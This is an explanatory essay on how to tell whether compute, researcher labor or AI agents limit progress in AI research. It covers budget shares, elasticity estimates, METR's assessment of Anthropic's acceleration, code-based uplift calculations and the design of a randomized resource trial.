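Research tasks vary much more in how long they take than factory parts do. One analysis takes an hour and another takes a month, so a one-week audit can make any stage look like the constraint. The auditor needs to observe enough weeks to include several long tasks, but the team may have changed its methods by then.

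A researcher who is reading or thinking may look idle while doing the most useful work of the week. Time diaries can count this as work, but software that tracks typing will not. Chips that stand idle while a team decides what to try next are starved in the factory sense, and the input they lack is research judgment. If an auditor records only "no job submitted", the audit will show how long the chips were idle but not why.

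## What do spending and internal prices show?

Managers who spend a million dollars on chips give up whatever else the money would have bought, so budgets reflect tradeoffs that interview answers don't require. If managers spend well, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity (see the first section), so the share shows how much they think the input matters. It doesn't show which input binds, because an extra dollar would then add the same output whichever input it bought.

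### What a budget share measures

The simplest case is σ = 1, where research effort is F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ), with K for research compute and L for labor. Let r be the price of a unit of compute and w the wage. A dollar spent on compute adds γF/(rK) to effort, and a dollar spent on labor adds (1 − γ)F/(wL). If the two are equal, then

rK / wL = γ / (1 − γ).

Compute's share of the budget is therefore γ, the elasticity of effort with respect to compute. Suppose a company spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on staff. Ten percent more compute would raise effort by 5.9 percent and cost $6 million. Ten percent more staff would raise effort by 3.9 percent and cost $4 million. Compute has the higher elasticity, but each extra percent of effort costs about $1 million either way.

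The shares also equal the elasticities at other values of σ, but they change with prices unless σ = 1.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate elasticities from budget shares in this way for other sciences. American universities spent about 14 percent of their chemistry research budgets on equipment in 2020, about 15 percent in physics and materials science, and 7 to 11 percent in engineering. If the chemistry share equals the elasticity, 10 percent more equipment would add 1.3 percent to output. But universities buy much of their equipment with grants, so the share may reflect what funders will pay for more than what chemists need.

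### How changing prices reveal σ

For any σ, the condition that a dollar adds the same amount everywhere becomes

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)).

The last term is a constant, so if we plot log compute per researcher against the log of the wage relative to the price of compute, the points should lie on a line with slope σ. The table shows what a company would do if it had been spending equally on both inputs and the price of compute then halved relative to the wage.

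| σ | Compute per researcher | Compute's share of the budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 67% |

If companies spend a larger share of their money on compute when it gets cheaper, compute and labor are substitutes. If the share falls, they are complements.

### Four AI companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated this slope from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Few of the numbers they needed were public, so they put them together from several sources:

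- Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
- Wages came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- The price of compute was the hourly rent of the GPUs each company probably used, adjusted for their speed.
- Research compute was one third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates each company used to train its models. The fraction is OpenAI's reported ratio of research to training spending in 2024, applied to every company and year.

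The first regression gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. With equal weights on the two, ten times the labor would multiply research effort by 4.6, and adding more labor could raise it without limit.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute as an input with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about larger models. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, ten times the labor would add nothing.

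### Why one assumption reverses the result

The same spending can support both answers. Consider an invented company in two different years, with a wage of $300,000 in both:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 400 |
| Units of research compute | 100 | 6,400 |
| Price of a unit of compute | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Compute's share of the research budget | 25% | 57% |
| Units used in the largest training run | 300 | 19,200 |
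| Experiments at 1% of that size | 33 | 33 |
| Price of one such experiment | $300,000 | $4.8 million |

If the input is raw compute, it became four times cheaper relative to researchers, and the company used 16 times as much of it per researcher, so σ is ln 16 / ln 4 = 2. If the input is experiments near the frontier, each one became 16 times more expensive, and the company ran a quarter as many per researcher, so σ is ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5. Compute's share of the budget rose either way, which suggests substitution if the input's price fell and complementarity if it rose.

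The number of experiments is 33 in both years only because Whitfill and Wu assume, for all their data, that research compute is a third of training compute. They warn that this assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. If the fraction is off by the same factor every year, the constant absorbs the error and the estimates are unaffected, but both estimates are off if the fraction changed over time. One third may also be too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than a third as much, though You counts any run that didn't directly shape a released model as an experiment.

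Adding training compute to the regression lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. This favors the second version, because σ should not have changed if raw compute were the right input. But it isn't strong evidence either, because Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from training compute. The added variable therefore automatically accounts for most of the variation, leaving little to explain except headcount.

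They also tried other versions of the data:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only wage differences that follow local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column but not the left. In the left-hand column, calculating compute prices differently brought σ below 1, to 0.89, although that is only about one standard error from 1. With this lower σ, a tenfold increase in labor would multiply effort by 2.9 instead of 4.6. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

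The headcounts are another weakness, because companies that began selling products probably hired a growing share of salespeople and support staff. If so, compute per researcher rose faster than the data show. Whitfill and Wu also left out AI labor, which was reasonable until about 2024 but would not be now.

### Agents as another line in the budget

AI agents supply labor but run on chips, so a company can use the same accelerator for an experiment or for an agent that designs one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In this model, σ is how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation that draws on estimates for capital and labor in general, not on measurements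 in an AI company.

In the model, the share of spending that should go to agents falls as their number grows and rises as they learn to do more tasks. Suppose agents can do half of all research tasks, an agent-workday is worth a human workday, and there are 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, as at OpenAI in August 2026. With σ at 0.61, the elasticity of research effort is 0.33 for agents and 0.67 for people, so a company that spends well would spend half as much on agents as on people. If it doubled the number of agents, their elasticity would fall to 0.24, because the tasks that only people can do would limit progress. If agents had also learned to do 70 percent of the tasks, their elasticity would be 0.56.

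So when agents get cheaper and their share of the budget still rises, the reason could be that they can do more kinds of work or that σ is above 1, and the budget can't distinguish the two. In the same example, once agents could do more than 76 percent of tasks, there would be too few agents to do all of those tasks. People would go back to doing some of them, and adding inference compute would help more than making agents more capable.

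In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, knowing σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty, while knowing how fast AI efficiency improves would remove 45 percent. The dispute about σ may still matter, because the model leaves out experiment compute, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

### What AI companies spend on compute and staff

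The public figures on research budgets are thin. Cunningham and colleagues list what exists:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers' pay as a share of the cost of training models | about a third |
| Growth in staff at frontier companies, 2023–25 | 2 to 3 times a year |
| Growth in the total stock of AI chips | about 3.3 times a year |
| Inference compute as a share of research spending | no data |

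If labor's share in research were also a third, ten times the staff would multiply research effort by about 2.2 at σ = 1. The one-third figure dates from 2024 and covers the cost of developing particular models, so the share for research as a whole could be quite different.

The best recent figures are for spending on agents. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up 40 percent of total compensation at these companies, so a researcher with a $300,000 salary would cost $750,000. AI would then account for 44 percent of the combined cost of the researcher and the agents.

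The median also understates the average. In mid-August, when the median was just over $600 a day, OpenAI put the 90th percentile at over $7,000. The top tenth of users therefore contributed at least $700 a day to the average across the whole research organization. The 40% between the median and the 90th percentile added at least $240, so the average was at least $940. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users, or nearly $6 million a year.

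An annual total extrapolated from one day's usage is out of date almost immediately. Emberson also uses list prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits that rate of doubling. Prices are also falling. ITPro cites an index in which a million tokens, the units of text that models process, cost over $2 in June 2026 and 99 cents in early September. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Anyone who repeats Whitfill and Wu's regression with agents included will have to choose between the price of a token and the price of a given quality of work, and that choice could again determine the result.

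OpenAI's costs differ from list prices and depend on how it would otherwise use the chips. If the chips would otherwise serve paying customers, OpenAI gives up roughly the list price, less the cost of selling. If they would otherwise be idle, the cost is little more than the electricity.

It also matters who decides how much to use. If researchers can use agents for free, they will keep starting them until the last one is worth almost nothing, so the marginal value could be near zero even at $600,000 a year. If each team lead can spend the money on either agents or a hire, the same figure is good evidence that agents are worth about what they cost. OpenAI's figures don't settle which case is closer to the truth.

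### Prices inside an organization

Teams within an organization usually get chips through quotas and don't pay for them. Managers can find out how much the chips are worth to each team by letting teams buy or trade them.

The mildest version is a charge-back, in which teams pay for what they use from their own budgets. Suppose a team uses 50,000 GPU-hours a month when they are free and 30,000 when they cost $3 each. The 20,000 hours it gave up were worth less than $3 each to the team. Alibaba's discounted price for low-priority jobs works similarly.

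If teams can trade quotas, the price shows what the last GPU-hour is worth to both buyer and seller. Trades between chips and staff are even more useful. Suppose a GPU-hour rents for $3 outside, a researcher costs $24,000 a month, and teams regularly give up 12,000 GPU-hours a month to get one more researcher. They are giving up $36,000 of compute for $24,000 of labor, so the organization should hire more people and rent fewer chips, unless it can't find the people.

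Auctions can set prices for many teams at once. In 1968, the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described one of the first auctions for computing, at Harvard. Users of a shared machine bid for time in an artificial currency, and people with more important projects got more of the currency. It returned to its owner after use, so users had no reason to use up their balances before the end of the month, as researchers on the French supercomputer Jean Zay may have done.

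Google engineers led by Murray Stokely described a larger auction in 2009. Teams bid for bundles of long-term resource quotas in the company's computing clusters. Software then simulated a clock auction, raising the price of each oversubscribed resource until demand no longer exceeded supply. All teams paid the same price per unit. Google set higher starting prices in busy clusters and lower ones in quiet clusters to steer teams towards spare capacity.

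In Google's auction experiment, teams moved from congested clusters to emptier ones. Some paid large premiums to stay, because moving would have taken engineering work. Such a premium depends on the value of engineers' time as well as the value of the machines. Suppose a team pays an extra $1 an hour on 20,000 hours a month to avoid a move that would take 120 hours of an engineer's time, or $18,000 at $150 an hour. After a year, it has spent $240,000 to save $18,000 of labor. Either the engineer's time is worth more than ten times what it costs, or nobody on the team has compared the premium with the cost of moving. The auction was for general computing and took place well before AI research needed large blocks of accelerators, so it shows that such a market can work but not what GPU-hours are worth in an AI company today.

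If teams can spend their credits only on chips, the auction shows that they value an H100 in March more than a V100 in April, but not whether they value either chip more than another researcher. To compare compute with people, teams need a budget that can buy both.

Managers can compare the internal price of a resource with the rent for it outside, just as they can compare that rent with the value of the last job admitted to a cluster. This works only if team budgets are realistic, because doubling everyone's credits will double the bids without making any experiment more useful.

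### Why spending can mislead

Long contracts make a budget reflect old expectations. Suppose the company that spends $60 million on chips and $40 million on staff signed its contract when GPU-hours cost $3, and they now cost $2. The same GPU-hours would cost $40 million today, so compute's share is 50 percent instead of 60. An analyst should use the current rental price, as Whitfill and Wu did, but the company may still hold more chips than it would choose now.

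Sometimes a company can't buy more chips at any price. If this company wanted $60 million worth and the supplier delivered only half, compute would make up 43 percent of its spending. Its elasticity would still be 0.6 if σ = 1, and another dollar of chips would add twice as much effort as another dollar of staff. The share is low because compute is the binding constraint. The same applies to researchers nobody can hire, and to research judgment, which rarely has its own budget line.

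Teams also hoard chips. A team lead who expects a shortage next quarter will bid for chips the team doesn't need yet, or refuse to sell spare ones. The fear of not getting chips back then raises the internal price, which can be high even while chips are idle. Companies can also hoard by ordering early or buying more than they can use.

Rivalry between companies has similar effects. A company may build a large cluster because its competitors are building one, or pay a researcher millions partly to keep them from working elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of these budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, which gives managers a reason to buy what investors like to see. If all four companies in Whitfill and Wu's data followed one another, their budgets amount to far fewer than 27 independent choices.

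Managers can also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't minimize its costs, its budget shares still show what it believes about the value of each input. A large compute budget is therefore evidence that managers think compute matters, which is different from evidence that it does. Their opinion may be better than most, since they spent money on it, but the programmers in METR's first trial had used AI for months and still misjudged whether it helped.

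One inexpensive check is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as a substitute for an experiment. If staff make up 40 percent of the budget, twice the researchers should give about 1.3 times the effort at σ = 1, and twice the compute about 1.5 times. A manager who says 1.7 for researchers and 1.1 for compute either disagrees with how the budget is split or can't carry out the split they would prefer. The next question is what stops them from hiring more researchers.

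## What happens when one resource is actually increased?

The most direct way to test whether compute is the binding constraint is to buy more and see what changes. Asking managers what twice the compute would do, or looking at utilization figures and budgets, only allows an inference.

The test is easy to misread when another resource increases at the same time. Suppose the three-resource organization from the first section buys 10 percent more GPUs, and an eleventh researcher starts the next quarter. Over that quarter, output rises from 80 experiments a month to 88. The extra researcher-hours explain the whole gain, but someone who overlooked the new hire would credit the GPUs. Chips and people often arrive together because the same funding pays for both.

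Teams also need time to adapt to an increase. If a team has worked with four GPUs for years and gets forty, someone first has to rewrite its code to run on several machines. Output may fall in the first month, and a manager who measures it then will conclude that the chips were useless. After a year, so much else will have changed that it is hard to tell what effect the chips had.

Output is also hard to measure. Extra GPUs raise the number of experiments almost automatically, and extra coding help does the same for lines of code, but neither increase shows that the organization learned more. The measure should be something that the extra resource can't raise by itself.

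### Anthropic's pace of progress

The largest recent change in any input to AI research is probably the labor that AI systems supply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models since it began using that labor. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees worked at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received free tokens but no payment.

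METR measured output with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analyzing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
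| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well, so the choice of method matters at least as much as that uncertainty. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later pace look faster than it is. However, including unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. It also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

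METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR had to separate the causes by judgment because it had only a before-and-after comparison of one company, with no similar company that went without AI.

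In a staff interview, one researcher told METR that people were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model. Yet METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. These views are compatible, because compute can be the resource that would help researchers most today while the company can still buy enough of it to keep accelerating.

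Outsiders can't check how METR reached that view. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving its models' capabilities and safety work. METR disclosed all this and said readers would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

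### Did AI or compute speed up the research?

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not the possibility that Anthropic had also given its researchers many more chips for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company in Anthropic's position would have had a strong incentive to do so, and that if Anthropic did, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

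The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress in software is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula from the first section, with σ = 1. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive:

1. If compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast.
2. An extra GPU-hour is now also worth 1.46 times as much, because researchers have more ideas to test on it.
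3. If a GPU-hour costs the same as before, the company gains by adding compute until the last GPU-hour is worth only what it costs. This happens when research compute has doubled too.
4. Progress is then 2^0.55 × 2^0.45, or 2, times as fast.

In this model, 55 percent of the gain comes from more productive researchers and 45 percent from compute (measured in logarithms, so that the two parts add up). Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. The result is that 44 percent of the acceleration comes from AI, 36 percent comes from research compute, and 20 percent is unexplained.

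The third step assumes that the cost of another GPU-hour doesn't rise as the company uses more. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since the extra chips have to come from new purchases, training runs or paying customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80 percent only if that cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. The table applies the same model to other cost increases. Its middle column divides the credit between only AI and compute, as the calculation of the 2.5 figure does. The last column multiplies the share in the middle column by 80 percent, as Tadepalli does for his headline figure.

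| Rise in the cost of a GPU-hour when research compute doubles | AI's share of the joint effect of AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 times | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 81% | 64% |

A 15 percent rise in cost is therefore enough to raise AI's share to half. The more modest conclusion, that compute explains a good part of the acceleration, is less sensitive to cost, since compute would still account for about 18 percent even if the cost doubled.

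Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move its chips. For AI to get 80 percent of the joint effect, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which he finds very hard to believe. Labor might also matter more than the model assumes, with an exponent of perhaps 0.9. He replies that AI companies seem to spend less on staff than on research compute, but this argument holds only if the companies spend well. If labor and compute are complements, as the researcher's remark about ideas and compute suggests, AI's share would stay below 75 percent even if the cost of compute quadrupled with each doubling.

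Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In the example, removing the AI but keeping the extra chips would cut the pace from 2 to 1.37, and also returning to the old amount of compute would cut it to 1. Since the company bought the chips because AI made them worth buying, someone could fairly give AI all the credit. The definition also matters for safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires a doubled pace plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

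METR's published reasons don't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI. Records of research compute could settle much of it. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. In the example, research compute has to reach twice the level it would otherwise have reached, so if it was on course to triple over the year, it would have had to grow about sixfold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and the same figures for each quarter since early 2024 would show whether research compute grew that much.

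### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses the doubled pace to estimate how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers. Larger training runs also contribute to progress. If better algorithms used to provide half of it and everything else continued as before, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace. If they provided two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Better algorithms depend on compute as well as labor. If the two have equal exponents and compute grows no faster than before, labor has to be sped up by the square of those figures, or about 6 to 9 times.

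Cotra allows for more uncertainty and estimates that researchers would need to be 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic employees reported in informal polls. But if research compute grew in proportion to researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli suggests, researchers would need to be only 2.5 to 3 times as productive, without adjusting for harder ideas.

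Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that more labor roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a compute bottleneck, which would rule out labor and compute being strong complements. He still thinks compute might become a bottleneck later. His conclusion depends on research compute not having grown much faster than before, which is uncertain. If it did, the doubling shows only that more of both inputs produced more progress, which would be true for any elasticity of substitution (σ) between them.

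### From merged code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa used a narrower measure of output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. AI had greatly reduced the effort of coding, and Kwa assumes it left other work unchanged. He then asked how much more each researcher was achieving overall.

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and σ between coding and other work is 1, then eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research output. Unlike the σ between labor and compute, this σ measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of thinking, planning and talking to colleagues. Kwa doesn't know its value, so he calculated the uplift for a range of values.

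| σ between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding that would explain the data | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. When σ is low, other work now holds researchers back, so they move time away from coding. The total can then rise eightfold only if AI speeds up each hour of coding enormously, which frees a lot of time for everything else. When σ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour is enough.

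The uplift varies little with σ because code rose only about eightfold. If it had risen thirtyfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2. With newer data, σ will probably matter much more.

The calculation rules out some values of σ. At σ = 0, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. Before AI, they spent half their time on the other work, so even instant coding could at most double both that work and the amount of useful code, which makes an eightfold rise impossible. Kwa thinks that researchers spend more than 17 percent of their time coding and that AI speeds up coding less than 23 times, so σ should be at least 0.5. Anthropic could measure σ by looking at how its researchers now spend their time. Other work has become the bottleneck if coding takes 17 percent, while a figure of 83 percent would mean that code can substitute for much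 of the other work.

There are several ways the uplift could be smaller than Kwa's estimate:

- AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first developer trial, ten developers could be compared with and without AI, and they wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with it. With a central value of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4, and Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.
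- Researchers may write code they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing one long experiment.
- Researchers may write too much code because it has become fun. Kwa assumes that they divide their time in the way that produces the most research, much as estimates from budgets assume that managers spend well.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa's central guess for the uplift is about 2.5.

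Even with an uplift of 2.83, Greenblatt's exponents imply that research overall would be only 1.77 times as fast if compute didn't change. Doubling its speed would require an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa notes that Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. More coding labor did raise output, but research judgment may now be the main limit.

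### Shocks to compute

An outside event sometimes changes how much compute an organization has, without anyone there choosing it. Studying such a change avoids one common source of error, since teams that ask for chips and get them may differ from teams that don't.

The best-known shock is the US export controls on advanced AI chips, which have applied to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. But comparing these companies' progress with Anthropic's wouldn't show how much compute matters, because they also differ in staff and funding and can learn from the outputs of stronger models (distillation). A shortage of chips also gives them more reason to write efficient code.

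Compute grants allow a cleaner comparison, because committees reject some projects that are almost as good as the ones they accept. A researcher could follow the ten projects just above the cutoff and the ten just below it for three years. If the accepted projects produced much more, compute was probably a limit. The comparison would understate the effect of compute if rejected teams found chips elsewhere. Twenty projects is also a small sample, so a program would do better to draw lots among all the proposals it considers about equally good.

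Accidents inside an organization can serve the same purpose. When half of a cluster fails for two weeks, managers can check which projects finished late. OpenAI's restriction on running its Astra model was a similar shock. Most of the chips moved to other work within a week, so other jobs were evidently ready to run.

Losing a resource is easier to study than gaining one, because the team already knows how to use what it had. But people protect their most important work during a shortage. If a team loses 20 percent of its chips for two weeks and postpones its less urgent runs, the effect will be smaller than if it had lost the chips for good.

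### A trial with 24 teams

An organization can assign extra resources by lot instead of waiting for an accident to change them. Suppose it has 24 research teams. It first sorts them into six sets of four that do comparable work, to keep the groups similar. Within each set, it draws lots to decide which team gets extra compute for eight weeks, which gets extra engineering help, which gets both and which gets neither. Each of the four groups then has six teams, and 12 teams in total get each resource.

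The extra compute is 16,000 GPU-hours per team, which costs $48,000 at $3 an hour. The extra help is one full-time engineer for 320 hours, which also costs $48,000 at $150 an hour. Because the costs are equal, it is easy to see which input gives more output per dollar. The whole trial costs about $1.15 million.

Before the draw, each team lists the research questions it wants to answer, including any it shelved for lack of chips or people, and writes down what would count as an answer. The developers in METR's study similarly listed their tasks in advance. After eight weeks, researchers from other teams read the results without knowing what each team received, and count the questions each team answered. The trial should also record experiments, GPU-hours and merged code, but none of these should be the main outcome.

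If teams normally answer 10 questions in eight weeks, the results could look like this:

| What limits the teams | Neither | Compute only | Help only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Engineering time | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Both at once | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Either, and the gains add up | 10 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Something else | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The trial has four groups because of the third row, where a manager who tried one input at a time would find that neither worked. In the last row, the limit may be review, data or research judgment, and a later trial could test one of these.

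Each team counts as part of the group it was randomly assigned to, whether or not it uses the extra resource. If half the teams leave their extra GPUs idle, excluding them would make compute look more valuable than it is.

### Why 24 teams may be too few

Research output varies a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with resources. Suppose the number of questions answered has a standard deviation of 4 across teams. To estimate the effect of compute, the organization compares the 12 teams that got it with the 12 that didn't. The standard error of that difference is 4 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 1.6 questions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the effect has to be about three times the standard error, or nearly 5 questions. A gain of 3 questions would be significant only about 40 percent of the time.

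The third row of the table is even harder to detect, because the trial must test whether the gain from having both inputs exceeds the sum of the separate gains. This comparison involves four groups of six teams, and its standard error is twice as large, about 3.3. The trial would detect an extra gain of 3 questions only about one time in seven. Detecting it reliably would take over 220 teams, compared with about 56 for a gain of 3 from compute.

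A trial of 24 teams is large enough to test whether more compute would double output, but too small to detect a gain of 10 or 20 percent. Even if the result isn't significant, one of the inputs may still be limiting output.

Adjusting for each team's earlier output would let the trial detect smaller effects. If output in the previous eight weeks has a correlation of 0.7 with output during the trial, the adjustment halves the unexplained variance and lowers the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect from 4.8 questions to about 3.4. Repeating the trial with new draws also helps, but a team that got an engineer in the first round may still be benefiting in the second.

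Even a trial with hundreds of teams can mislead if the teams share reviewers, because teams with extra compute can gain at the expense of the others. Suppose 24 teams produce 240 answers in eight weeks, which is as many as the reviewers can check. Twelve of the teams then get extra compute, submit 13 answers each, and get them in first. The reviewers have time for only 7 answers from each of the other teams. Extra compute appears to nearly double output, from 7 answers to 13, but the organization still completes 240. It should compare its total with the previous period's and watch the review queue.

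The extra chips should come from new capacity or from low-priority jobs. If the organization takes them from the teams that aren't getting extra compute, the difference between the groups will include those teams' loss as well as the other teams' gain.

Finally, eight weeks may be too short for teams to adapt. Telling teams what they drew two weeks early would let them prepare larger experiments and have work ready for the engineer. If the gain appears only in the last two weeks, the organization could let the teams keep their extra resources for another eight weeks to see whether the gain grows.
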